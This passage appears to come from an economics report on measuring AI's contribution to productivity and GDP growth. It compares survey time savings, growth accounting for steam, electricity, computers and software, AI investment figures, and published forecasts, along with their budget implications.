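The assumption that capital grows exactly in step with output is a simplification. Acemoglu's estimates of AI's effect on GDP range from 0.93% to about 1.56% over ten years, depending on how strongly investment responds. If hours don't change, output per hour rises by the same percentage as GDP. With a capital share of 0.4, the lower estimate implies that AI adds about 0.7% to the capital stock, less than it adds to output, while the higher estimate implies 2.25%, more than it adds to output. Capital can outgrow output because a firm that automates a task with AI replaces labor with chips and software, so it needs more capital for each dollar it produces.

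The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget forecasts for the US Congress, assumes a weaker capital response. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses CBO's published analysis to estimate the effect of an extra 0.5 pp a year of TFP growth in nonfarm business. That sector is about 75% of the economy, so this directly raises GDP growth by 0.38 pp a year, which makes GDP 3.8% higher after a decade. Once capital has responded, GDP is about 5% higher, or 1.3 times the direct effect. After thirty years GDP is 16% higher, and the ratio is still about 1.3. CBO expects faster growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount, which probably explains why firms in its projections don't add enough capital to keep pace with output.

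| Response of capital | Multiplier on TFP | Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.66% |
| As in CBO's analysis | 1.3 | 0.86% |
| Acemoglu, modest investment | 1.4 | 0.93% |
| In step with output | 1.67 | 1.10% |
| Acemoglu, strong investment | 2.4 | 1.56% |

For a ten-year estimate, a multiplier between 1.3 and 1.67 seems reasonable. It turns the 5.4% into 7% to 9%, or 0.7 to 0.9 pp a year. The choice of multiplier matters much less than the choice of exposure or adoption, but readers can't compare the result with other estimates unless the estimator states the multiplier.

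### Why the extra GDP is worth less than it looks

Suppose GDP is $100 and the economy uses $300 of capital. A TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by 66 cents with the same work and equipment. If capital then grows by 1.1%, firms have bought another $3.30 of equipment, which adds 44 cents, for a total gain of $1.10.

Unlike the 66 cents, the 44 cents required somebody to put $3.30 into equipment instead of spending it on themselves. If equipment loses 5% of its value a year, replacing what wears out takes 16.5 of the 44 cents. That leaves 27.5 cents, a return of about 8% on the money invested. If savers need roughly that return to postpone spending, the extra income only compensates them for the delay. Acemoglu therefore treats the TFP gain, not the GDP gain, as the better guide to welfare.

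In a reply to Acemoglu on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that TFP misses some of what consumers and producers gain, and that the cost of new investment doesn't cancel out its benefits. He has a point about consumers, since someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter gains something that appears in neither GDP nor TFP. On investment, he and Acemoglu disagree less than it seems. Investment that earns more than savers require makes people better off by the difference, but an estimator shouldn't count the whole 44 cents as a benefit.

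Dynan and colleagues note that AI-led growth might attract foreign capital. Data centres built with that money would raise US output per hour in full, but part of the income would go to lenders abroad.

### Counting the hours that workers save

A survey can approach output per hour from the other end, by asking workers how much time AI saves them now:

share of all hours saved = users' share of hours × proportion of their hours that users save

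The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimate the time saved by generative AI every quarter, using a national online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as saving no time. In the November 2024 survey, users saved 5.4% of their work hours, according to *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). Multiplying this by the share of workers who were users, about 21.8%, gives a saving of 1.2% of hours across all workers, close to the 1.1% productivity gain that the economists inferred for the whole workforce.

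*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026. AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If users work average hours, each saved about 5.5% of their work time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Savings per user were almost the same in 2024, so most of the growth in total time saved has come from more people using AI.

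These figures also imply a task saving of 26%, since in every 100 hours worked, workers spent 6.3 hours using AI on tasks that would otherwise have taken 8.5. This is close to Acemoglu's 27% and far below the 80% that Claude estimated from conversations. Claude's estimate is too high because it omits checking time, but the survey figure may be too low because people probably count an hour as assisted even if they used AI for only ten minutes of it.

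Workers in the survey already report larger labour savings than Acemoglu forecasts for the whole decade. In his forecast, AI saves 27% of the labour on 4.6% of tasks, or 1.2% of all labour, by the end of the ten years. Workers report saving 2.2% about two years in. Weighting the hours by pay would probably widen the gap, since FRED data for the first quarter of 2026 show savings of 3.2% in better-paid business and financial occupations, against 2.2% for all workers.

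Survey estimates of the time workers save could be too high or too low. If office workers misjudge their own work as badly as the developers in METR's trial did, the true saving could be close to zero. But the survey's highest answer is "more than 4 hours", so its results don't distinguish someone who saved five hours from someone who saved twenty. As agents take on longer tasks, the survey will miss more of the gain. The share of work hours assisted by AI is also uncertain. The St. Louis Fed's estimate for late 2024 ranged from 1.3% to 5.4%.

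If people spend the time they save on equally valuable work, output per hour rises by 2.2% once capital has caught up, because work that took 100 hours now takes 97.8. Before firms add any equipment, the gain is only 0.6 × 2.2%, or about 1.3%.

Companies' own figures tend to be larger. Fortune (2026), citing Goldman Sachs research, reports a saving of 60 minutes a day, or 12.5% of an eight-hour day. That is more than twice what the average user reports in the survey. If all of the 39.2% saved an hour a day, the national total would be 4.9% of hours instead of 2.2%. An hour is believable for firms that have built AI into their daily work, but much less so for the many users who open a chatbot twice a week.

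A gain that a firm reports also needs scaling down to the share of work it covers. Suppose an insurer reports that AI made its call centre 10% more productive, and the call centre accounts for 8% of its payroll. The insurer's overall gain is 0.8%. If similar firms employ a quarter of all workers and the rest gain nothing, the national gain is 0.2%. Managers may also credit AI with improvements that came from reorganising the work at the same time. Comparing the results with those of similar offices that didn't get the tool would reveal this.

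### Where the saved time goes

Both routes assume that saved time becomes output. If ten clerks together work 400 hours a week and settle 400 claims, AI that saves 5% of their time frees 20 hours a week.

| Use of the 20 hours | Claims settled | Hours recorded | Measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More output | 421 | 400 | up 5.3% |
| Fewer paid hours | 400 | 380 | up 5.3% |
| Better quality | 400 | 400 | usually unchanged |
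| Unrecorded leisure | 400 | 400 | unchanged |

Settling more claims in the same hours raises both GDP and output per hour, provided customers have that many claims to settle. Cutting paid hours instead raises only output per hour, so anyone estimating the effect on national income has to forecast hours separately.

The same gap could appear across the whole economy. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, AI cuts the number of workers by 6% over thirty years, while extra capital makes up for the lost labour. Output per worker then ends up 6.4% higher than GDP alone would suggest, which adds about 0.2 pp a year. Some workers might also choose shorter hours because they earn more. Output per hour would rise in that case too, and few people would consider the smaller rise in GDP a loss.

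Better quality is harder to measure. If the clerks use the spare time to explain decisions properly, customers are better off, but measured output rises only if statisticians can separate the improvement from an ordinary price rise. They do this fairly well for computers, whose speed they can measure, and poorly for advice or care.

Unrecorded leisure may be common where people work from home or where a manager can't see how long a task takes. If a clerk finishes by three o'clock but is paid until five, official statistics count the two hours of leisure as work. Bick and colleagues' survey would count those hours as saved, so its measure could rise even if official output per hour did not.

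The saved time can also go into work that adds little. According to Fortune, workers often put the time they save straight into more work, time spent on some tasks has risen by as much as 346%, and hours of deep focus have fallen by 2%. If the extra work is writing reports that nobody reads, the firm's output doesn't change. There is no good measure of how saved time divides between these uses, but an estimator can state the assumption as a single number, the fraction of saved time that becomes measured output. If that fraction is 70%, the 2.2% of hours saved becomes a measured gain of about 1.5%.

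### A higher level, then the old growth rate

The 2.2% compares output per hour with what it would have been without AI. It is the gain so far, not a yearly rate, and AI's contribution to growth is the change in that gain from one year to the next. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which carries the survey's full series, gives these shares of all work hours saved:

| Quarter | Hours saved |
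|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.41% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.62% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.81% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.75% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.00% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17% |

The share of work hours saved rose by 0.36 pp over the year to the second quarter of 2026. If all the saved time became output, AI added about 0.4 pp to growth in output per hour that year, or about 0.2 pp if firms had not yet added capital. If the share stayed at 2.17% for the following year, AI would add nothing to growth by this route, because workers would save no more time than before. A single quarter with almost no increase isn't evidence that the share has stopped rising, because it also dipped in the third quarter of 2025 and then recovered.

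The same distinction applies to forecasts. If AI adds a fixed amount to growth every year for ten years and then nothing, on top of 2% growth from other sources, the results are:

| Extra growth, pp a year | Output per hour higher after ten years | Growth during the decade | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 | 10.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
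| 1.8 | 19.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

The second column compounds the extra growth on its own. When the extra growth is added to a 2% baseline, the gains are slightly smaller, 10.2% instead of 10.5% in the third row. Once the boost ends after ten years, output per hour stays permanently higher but growth returns to 2.0%, so the average addition over twenty years is half the average over ten.

Adoption rarely proceeds at an even pace, so growth probably won't either. Suppose AI eventually raises output per hour by 10%, and firms take it up slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

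| Years | Share of the gain reached | Extra growth, pp a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 3–4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5–6 | 65% | 2.0 |
| 7–8 | 90% | 1.25 |
| 9–10 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 11 onwards | 100% | 0 |

AI's contribution averages 1 percentage point a year over the decade, but projecting growth forward from year six would give a forecast of 2 percentage points a year indefinitely, and measuring it in year two would suggest that AI adds very little.

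Growth can stay high only if the technology keeps improving or firms keep finding new uses for it. Dynan and colleagues implicitly assume one or the other when they use 0.5 pp a year for thirty years. If the gain came from a single ten-year wave of adoption, GDP would be about 5% higher after three decades, not 16%. Models have improved quickly enough since 2023 that a one-wave calculation is probably too low. But anyone who extends a yearly rate beyond the adoption period should explain where the later gains come from.

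### What a tenth of a point means for the federal budget

CBO's ten-year projections from February 2026 included faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI, which CBO expected to partly offset slow growth in the labour supply (CBO, 2026). Its forecast to 2028, published a month earlier, already included such an effect (CBO, 2026). According to Dynan and colleagues, the adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business.

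CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI, according to Bove (2026), *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*. This equals ten years of growth at an extra 0.1 percentage points a year, but partly by coincidence. The adjustment covers only nonfarm business, so its direct effect on GDP is about 0.75%. The extra capital multiplies that by about 1.3, which brings it back to about 1%. This is close to Acemoglu's range for GDP, so CBO's adjustment is near the bottom of the published estimates.

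CBO (2025) projects sustainable output from the labour force, the services of the capital stock and TFP, using a version of the standard growth model in which capital responds to the other two. An estimate of AI's effect on output per hour already includes that capital response, so entering it as TFP would count the response twice. CBO's headline productivity measure is output per member of the labour force, not per hour, so it also changes with the length of the working week.

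One tenth of a point is small next to the uncertainty in the forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-in-three chance that GDP growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%. Over ten years, though, a lasting increase of 0.1 pp in productivity growth would reduce total federal deficits by about $300 billion, and a decrease of that size would add about as much. This is CBO's rule of thumb, as given in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

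The size of the rule is easy to check. CBO's budget figures imply a GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026 and $46 trillion in 2036. If the gain grows evenly from 0.1% of GDP in the first year to 1% in the tenth, it totals roughly $2.3 trillion over the decade. Federal revenue is about 17.5% of GDP, so the Treasury would collect around $400 billion of that. Some spending would also rise, because new retirees' Social Security benefits follow wages and higher interest rates make the debt more expensive, so a net figure of $300 billion is plausible.

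CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* puts deficits for 2027 to 2036 at $24.4 trillion, so the AI adjustment is worth a little over 1% of that total. If AI did nothing for productivity, the government would borrow about $300 billion more than projected. CSIS's larger figure of $2.2 trillion reflects the risk that the whole pickup in output per hour since 2022 is temporary. By the same rule, $2.2 trillion would correspond to growth about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than projected.

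Applying the rule to another estimate requires subtracting the 0.1 pp that CBO has already included. An estimate of 0.5 pp a year is 0.4 pp above the baseline, which implies deficits about $1.2 trillion smaller over ten years. The rule is a reasonable rough guide for estimates of this size, but it becomes unreliable for much larger ones, because AI that raised growth by a full point or more could also change wages, employment and capital's share of income, all of which affect tax revenue.

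Even if AI adds 0.5 pp to TFP growth, the long-run budget savings depend on decisions Congress hasn't made. Dynan and colleagues find that this much extra growth, sustained for thirty years, would leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower than projected, about half of the expected rise. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. Spending on defence and on most programmes outside health and pensions has grown roughly in line with GDP for decades. If Congress continues to raise it as incomes grow, much of the projected saving will not happen.

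## Estimating from investment and capital, as was done for steam and computers

Economists can also estimate a technology's contribution without knowing which tasks it speeds up. They measure how efficiently the economy makes the capital goods that embody the technology, such as steam engines, computers or software, and how much of this capital each worker has. Economic historians have done this for steam and electricity, and Federal Reserve economists did it for the computer boom, so the method lets us compare AI directly with earlier technologies.

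### The production effect and the use effect

The production effect is the gain from making the new capital goods more efficiently, calculated by applying Hulten's theorem to the producers of those goods. The use effect is the gain from having more of those goods per hour of work anywhere in the economy, which is the capital-deepening term of the growth-accounting identity for this kind of capital.

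contribution to growth in output per hour = (TFP growth in making the technology × its share of output) + (growth of its capital per hour × its share of income)

If AI producers account for 4% of output and their TFP grows by 5% a year, the production effect is 4% × 5%, or 0.2 pp a year. If AI capital earns 1% of national income and the amount of it per hour worked grows by 30% a year, the use effect is 1% × 30%, or 0.3 pp a year. Together, the two effects add 0.5 pp to annual growth in output per hour.

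The income share is the hardest of the four numbers to measure, because firms own most of their equipment and pay no rent on it. Statisticians therefore estimate the rent that would cover the owner's return and the equipment's loss of value. Equipment that goes out of date quickly needs a higher rent, so it earns a large share of income relative to its value. A $10,000 server that loses a third of its value each year, owned by someone who needs a 7% return, would rent for about $4,000 a year. In a $30 trillion economy, $750 billion of such servers would earn $300 billion a year, which is the 1% in the example.

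A country that imports all its AI chips gets the full use effect but no production effect, because efficiency gains in chipmaking raise TFP in the countries where the chips are made.

The formula omits spillovers, meaning TFP gains in other industries that come from reorganising work around the technology. It also measures a gross contribution. If a mill owner buys a steam engine instead of a water wheel, the formula counts everything the engine adds as steam's contribution, without subtracting what the water wheel would have added.

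### Steam, electricity and computers

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied the method to Britain between 1760 and 1910. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam added only 0.01 percentage points (pp) a year to growth in output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 pp between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 pp a year in 1850–70, about 80 years after the patent.

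Railways accounted for most of that peak. Their TFP grew by 3.5% a year and their output was 4.0% of GDP, which gives a production effect of 0.14 pp. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and earned 2.1% of income, which gives a use effect of 0.12 pp. Engines in mines and factories added another 0.12 pp.

Steam was slow to raise productivity because the early engines were expensive to run. Watt's engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that high-pressure engines later did with 5, so water power stayed cheaper for many mills. In 1830, steam engines had only just matched water as a source of power and made up about 1.5% of the capital stock, so even fast growth in steam added little to productivity growth.

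*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) found that electricity contributed 0.56 pp a year in the United States in 1899–1929. The biggest gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. The table adds up the components for each technology. The computing rows are estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve, which Crafts reproduces.

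| Technology and period | Production effect | Use effect | Spillovers | Total, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1800–30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | not estimated | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.20 | 0.18 | not estimated | 0.38 |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1929 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, US, 1919–29 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Computing, US, 1974–90 | 0.27 | 0.41 | not estimated | 0.68 |
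| Computing, US, 1991–95 | 0.41 | 0.46 | not estimated | 0.87 |
| Computing, US, 1996–2001 | 0.77 | 1.02 | not estimated | 1.79 |

In the 1920s, the two effects accounted for less than a third of electricity's contribution. Most of it came from factories that gave each machine its own motor and could then rearrange the whole floor. Economic historians estimated this spillover by comparing industries. Productivity accelerated most in those that adopted the motors fastest, which implied an extra 2.4 pp a year of TFP growth in manufacturing, or about 0.7 pp for the whole economy. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much the formula could miss if AI's largest gains also come from reorganising work.

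Computing added more to yearly growth in output per hour than steam ever did, even in 1974–90, when many economists thought it was adding almost nothing. In 1996–2001 it supplied 1.79 of the 2.43 percentage points of yearly growth. This boom came about 25 years after the first microprocessor of 1971, a much shorter delay than for steam or electricity.

The economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got a smaller figure for much the same boom, a total contribution of 1.07 percentage points a year in 1995–98. Crafts attributes most of the difference to their broader measure of national income, which includes the services that households get from their own cars and appliances. Dividing by a larger income makes computing's share smaller. Two careful teams thus differed by more than half a percentage point on a technology that statisticians already measured well, so there is little reason to expect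 estimates for AI to agree more closely.

Part of computing's lead over steam also comes from better statistics. US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that is twice as fast at the same price counts as more capital, but nobody has done this for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raises computing's use and production effects by a little less than 0.1 percentage points a year each, so computing would still lead without it.

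### Software as a stand-in for AI

The national accounts have no separate category for AI capital, so Bontadini and colleagues measure the effects of producing and using software instead. They divide the economy into an upstream sector that creates commercial knowledge (software, research, designs, marketing and business processes) and a downstream sector that uses this knowledge to make everything else. A company that writes face-recognition software is upstream, and an airport that screens passengers with it is downstream. A carmaker's in-house programmers also count as upstream.

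AI affects both sectors. Airports and banks use it, as earlier industries used steam and electricity, and programmers use it to write software, including better AI. Bontadini and colleagues call the second use an innovation in the method of innovation. Their older example is hybrid corn, which gave breeders a way to develop better varieties for each region but had few uses outside farming. Almost any industry could use steam, but it didn't speed up invention itself. AI plausibly combines steam's wide use with hybrid corn's effect on invention.

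They estimate that software contributed 1.0 pp of the 2.0% annual growth in output per hour in US nonfarm business between 2017 and 2024. Software industries made up 6.3% of the sector and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year, for a production effect of 0.37 pp (multiplying the two averages gives 0.35). Software capital earned 6.9% of income and grew by nearly 10% a year per hour worked, for a use effect of 0.67 pp. Oliner and Sichel estimated a use effect of only 0.27 pp for software in the late 1990s, on a roughly comparable definition.

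About half of the 0.67 pp comes from software research and development, which official accounts classify as research and which Bontadini and colleagues had to estimate from business surveys. About a third comes from software companies' use of their own software, so the part that comes from the rest of the economy having more software is nearer 0.45 pp.

Growth accounts from the BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, offer a partial check. Software capital contributed 0.29 pp a year to economic growth in 2021–24, up from 0.19 pp in 1997–2021, and the contribution of research capital rose from 0.12 to 0.24 pp (BEA 2026). These figures cover the whole economy, including government and housing, where software matters less, so they are broadly consistent with a use effect of 0.67 pp in nonfarm business. TFP growth gives less support, since it was 0.60% a year in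 2021–24, slightly below the 0.66% of the earlier period.

### From software to AI

Treating software's 1.0 pp as AI's contribution assumes that AI drove the growth of software after 2017. Bontadini and colleagues chose that year because it was when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But most businesses could not use a language model until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they had access to one for only two of the seven years.

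Generative AI cannot have been the main cause of the acceleration. Software contributed 0.4 pp a year in 2012–17. If it had continued at that rate through 2022, it would have needed to contribute 2.5 pp in both 2023 and 2024 to raise the 2018–24 average to 1.0 pp, which is more than the total growth in output per hour in an average year of that period. Most of the acceleration must have come before 2023, from things like cloud computing and perhaps the rush to online work in the pandemic.

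Generative AI was also probably too small to explain most of software's growth in those years. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the computing used for AI in the United States was worth $37 billion in 2023, or about 0.13% of GDP. Software capital, as Bontadini and colleagues define it, earned income equal to roughly 5% of GDP, nearly forty times as much. The comparison is rough, because computing isn't the same as software and AI can improve programs that run on ordinary machines.

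If AI were defined to include the machine learning that banks, retailers and advertisers have used since the 2010s, more of the 1.0 pp would count as AI, but any baseline drawn from recent growth already includes this gain. It isn't clear that software's share of productivity growth has risen, since it was also half in 2012–17 (0.4 of 0.8 pp).

Bontadini and colleagues say that a definitive answer needs more research and that their result assumes software reflects AI. It seems better to treat the 1.0 pp as evidence of how much a software-like technology can contribute once its shares are large. AI does start from a much better position than steam did, which supports their estimate. Software production is already about 4% of GDP in some countries, a share that steam, including the railways, did not reach until the 1860s. AI also runs on networks and devices that people already own.

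Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) look for AI more directly in their follow-up, *Is Software Eating the World?* They propose tracking the share of income that AI capital earns and the rate at which its rental price falls. Both are hard to interpret at present because most firms rent AI through the cloud. If a bank pays for an AI service by the month, the accounts treat the payment as a running cost, like electricity, and record the chips as the cloud company's capital. The bank therefore appears to have no AI capital, and any time its staff save appears as growth in its TFP. They find that prices are falling fast enough to suggest wide use in future, but that firms have so far made too few organisational changes to benefit fully.

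### The projection of up to 1 point

For the future, Bontadini and colleagues assume that AI makes TFP grow faster upstream than in the rest of the economy. Knowledge goods then become steadily cheaper, and downstream firms buy more of them. In the long run this adds

extra growth in output per hour = TFP advantage × (upstream share of output + upstream capital's share of income ÷ labour share)

The US estimate uses an advantage of 2.5 points, sets both shares at 15%, and takes a labour share of 0.6. The bracket is then 0.15 + 0.15/0.6 = 0.40, and 2.5 × 0.40 gives 1 pp a year. The European estimate uses an advantage of 1 point and shares of 10%, which gives about 0.3 pp a year. Europe invests less in knowledge goods, and TFP in its software industries has grown much more slowly. In 2015–19, software's production effect was 0.17 pp a year in the United States but only 0.04 pp in a group of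 ten EU countries.

The 2.5 points come from the same comparison as the backward-looking estimate. Software TFP grew 2.1 points a year faster than TFP in nonfarm business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute all of this 2.6-point increase to generative AI, which the dates don't support. They also assume that AI will have the same effect on marketing, design and research that they attribute to it in software. The table changes these two assumptions.

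| Case | Share of output and income | TFP advantage, points | Extra growth, pp a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published central case, United States | 15% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| AI explains half of software's speed-up | 15% | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Gains stay within software | 6% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Both changes | 6% | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| AI speeds up knowledge work twice as much | 15% | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Published central case, Europe | 10% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

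The last US case is plausible, because coding tools have improved a lot since the data end in 2024. But the estimates vary widely depending on how much faster AI makes the production of knowledge, and there is little historical evidence on that. The shares could also fall if software gets cheaper and firms don't buy much more of it. Bontadini and colleagues allow for some decline by using 15%, when the current US share of investment is about 18%.

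The 1 pp result is a long-run growth rate, and the model doesn't specify how many years the economy takes to reach it, so it shouldn't be used directly in a ten-year forecast. It already includes the response of capital, but it could be too low because it leaves out spillovers and scientific breakthroughs.

### AI spending in the GDP figures

News reports on AI's contribution to growth often cite a figure that measures spending on AI, not its effect on productivity. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a St. Louis Fed analysis, found that investment in information-processing equipment, software, research and data centres contributed 0.97 percentage points to US GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, before subtracting imports.

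A company that buys $1 million of foreign servers adds $1 million to investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) therefore subtract net imports of computers and parts from spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They estimate that in the last quarter of 2025 this spending added 0.75 pp to GDP growth and imports subtracted 0.61 pp, for a net contribution of 0.14 pp, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026 the net contribution was 0.73 pp out of GDP growth of 2.1%.

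Soto and colleagues warn that these are approximations. Their computer category includes ordinary office machines, their power category includes factory equipment, and they leave out data-centre networking gear because official figures combine it with items such as mobile phones. Spending is still growing quickly. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew by 3.4%, and that imports of AI goods again held growth down.

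Spending and productivity can move differently. If a cloud company spends $100 billion on imported servers, GDP doesn't change in the year of purchase, but the servers then add to capital per hour for as long as they run. With the 40% rental rate used earlier, they would earn about $40 billion in the first year, or 0.13% of a $30 trillion economy. If the company spends $100 billion on American builders instead, GDP rises by 0.33% that year, but the builders work more hours, so output per hour hardly changes. If construction continues at $100 billion the next year, it adds nothing to GDP growth. If it stops, growth falls, even though the country still has the data centre.

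Korinek and McKelvey provide estimates that allow a rough calculation of the use effect for AI computing. They estimate the number of chips running in American data centres from the centres' electricity consumption, and value the chips' time at market rental rates. This gives $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.3% and 0.7% of GDP. The amount of computing, measured in units of one standard chip, roughly tripled in 2025. That increase is a logarithmic growth of about 1.14, and multiplying it by the average income share over the two years, 0.5%, gives a use effect of nearly 0.6 pp.

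That is close to the 0.65 pp a year that computer hardware contributed in 1996–2000, according to Crafts's account of Oliner and Sichel's figures. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 0.25 pp. BEA's official accounts put computer hardware's contribution at 0.04 pp a year in 2021–24, lower than before. Some of the difference arises because AI computing was tiny at the start of that period, and ordinary computers may also have contributed less than they used to.

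The 0.6 pp estimate depends on the assumption that capital adds as much to output as it earns in rent. That assumption is less safe for AI than for older equipment. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half the computing goes into training and research, which adds to output only if the resulting models are useful. If companies have built ahead of demand, the true contribution is smaller, and the shortfall will appear as weaker TFP growth.

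### Counting better AI as more AI

The estimate of 0.6 percentage points counts chips, but the same chip now produces many more useful answers than it did two years ago because the models running on it are more efficient. A statistician who adjusts for quality would count this improvement as growth in AI output, as US statisticians do for faster computers.

Official figures currently make little adjustment for quality improvements from AI. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's office software, which costs $70 a year for a personal subscription and $30 more with AI features. Measured real output doesn't change if price collectors treat the extra $30 as a price rise, but it rises by 43% if they treat it as payment for a better product.

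Korinek and McKelvey go much further, tracking the lowest price at which a customer can buy a given level of performance on standard tests and adjusting for models' longer answers. On this measure, the price of AI output falls by 94% a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. With spending growing 2.4-fold a year, total AI output grows about 24-fold.

Korinek and McKelvey treat AI as a separate island that imports electricity and labour and exports answers. In 2025 the island's GDP was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines, and its real growth was over 2,600%. If all of AI's quality gains passed into the economy's final output, US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound.

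Even the upper bound depends heavily on the formula, since multiplying a share by a growth rate works well only for modest changes. AI's share of GDP was 0.35% in 2024, and multiplying that by 2,658% growth gives 9.3 percentage points for 2025. Using the average share over the two years and logarithmic growth gives about 1.9 points from the same data. The choice of formula made little difference for steam, but economists have to state it when an output grows 27-fold in a year.

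Quality adjustment would also change the two effects more than it would change total productivity, because most AI output goes to other businesses. Suppose a law firm spends the same amount on an AI service as last year, but statisticians judge the service to be ten times better. The AI company's real output rises tenfold, which raises the production effect. The law firm's real input of AI services also rises tenfold, so if its own output hasn't changed, its measured TFP falls by an offsetting amount. Output per hour in the whole economy stays the same. Bontadini and colleagues note that when US statisticians introduced a quality-adjusted price for cloud services, GDP didn't change, but some of it moved between industries.

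The total does change when AI counts as a final product, for example when consumers subscribe to a chatbot or a company invests in AI software that it will use for years. Replacing the growth in chips in the use-effect calculation with Korinek and McKelvey's figure for growth in AI output would raise the 2025 estimate from 0.6 pp to about 1.6 pp. But the higher estimate would be right only if a model that scores better on tests, or costs less for the same score, were worth proportionally more to its users. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise ten documents a day, for example, gains little from being able to afford 160. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

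It therefore seems best to base the central estimate of output per hour on the growth in computing and to show the quality-adjusted figure separately. The gap between the two could narrow. Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI prices fall so fast because each model competes mainly with other models. If AI becomes able to do most of what workers do, its price will depend more on what workers earn, and may fall more slowly or even rise. Growth in AI output would then raise GDP much more directly.

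## Building a scenario range and reading the published ones

Any method can produce several defensible estimates, so it helps to know where a new figure falls among the published ones. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. But the list puts TFP, output per hour and GDP in one column, and the forecasts cover different places and periods.

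### The main estimates in one unit

Published estimates can be converted to annual growth in output per hour by turning ten-year totals into annual rates and dividing TFP gains by the labour share, 0.6. The division is valid only if capital keeps pace with output. Where economists published their own figure for output per hour, that figure is preferable. The forecasts from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because they rest on GPT-4 and earlier models.

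In March 2023 Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would raise annual growth in US output per hour by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years. According to Cunningham, they took 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They counted a job as replaced if AI could do at least half of its tasks, and as helped if it could do between 10% and 49%. This gave 7% of US workers replaced, 63% helped and 30% unaffected. The ten years begin only after widespread adoption, so adding 1.5 points to growth from 2023 onwards would misread the forecast. In the past, productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of firms had adopted the technology.

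McKinsey's 2023 report is cited for two very different estimates. Cunningham lists 0.1 to 0.6 pp a year, while Haskel and Corrado quote 3.5 pp as the top of the range for the whole field. The 3.5 pp figure covers all automation technology, while the lower range covers generative AI alone, so only the lower range is comparable with the other estimates here.

Also in 2023, the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek reasoned that if AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. *AI and productivity* (2025), a blog post on the calculation, explains it as Hulten's theorem applied to a technology that makes labour more effective. The three economists describe the 60% as a share of value added but measure it by the wages paid for cognitive tasks. All US wages come to only about 60% of income, so the figure is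 more plausibly a share of wages. In that case TFP rises by 10.8% and output per hour by 18%, so the table treats the 18% as output per hour. The economists also add 1 pp a year for faster innovation.

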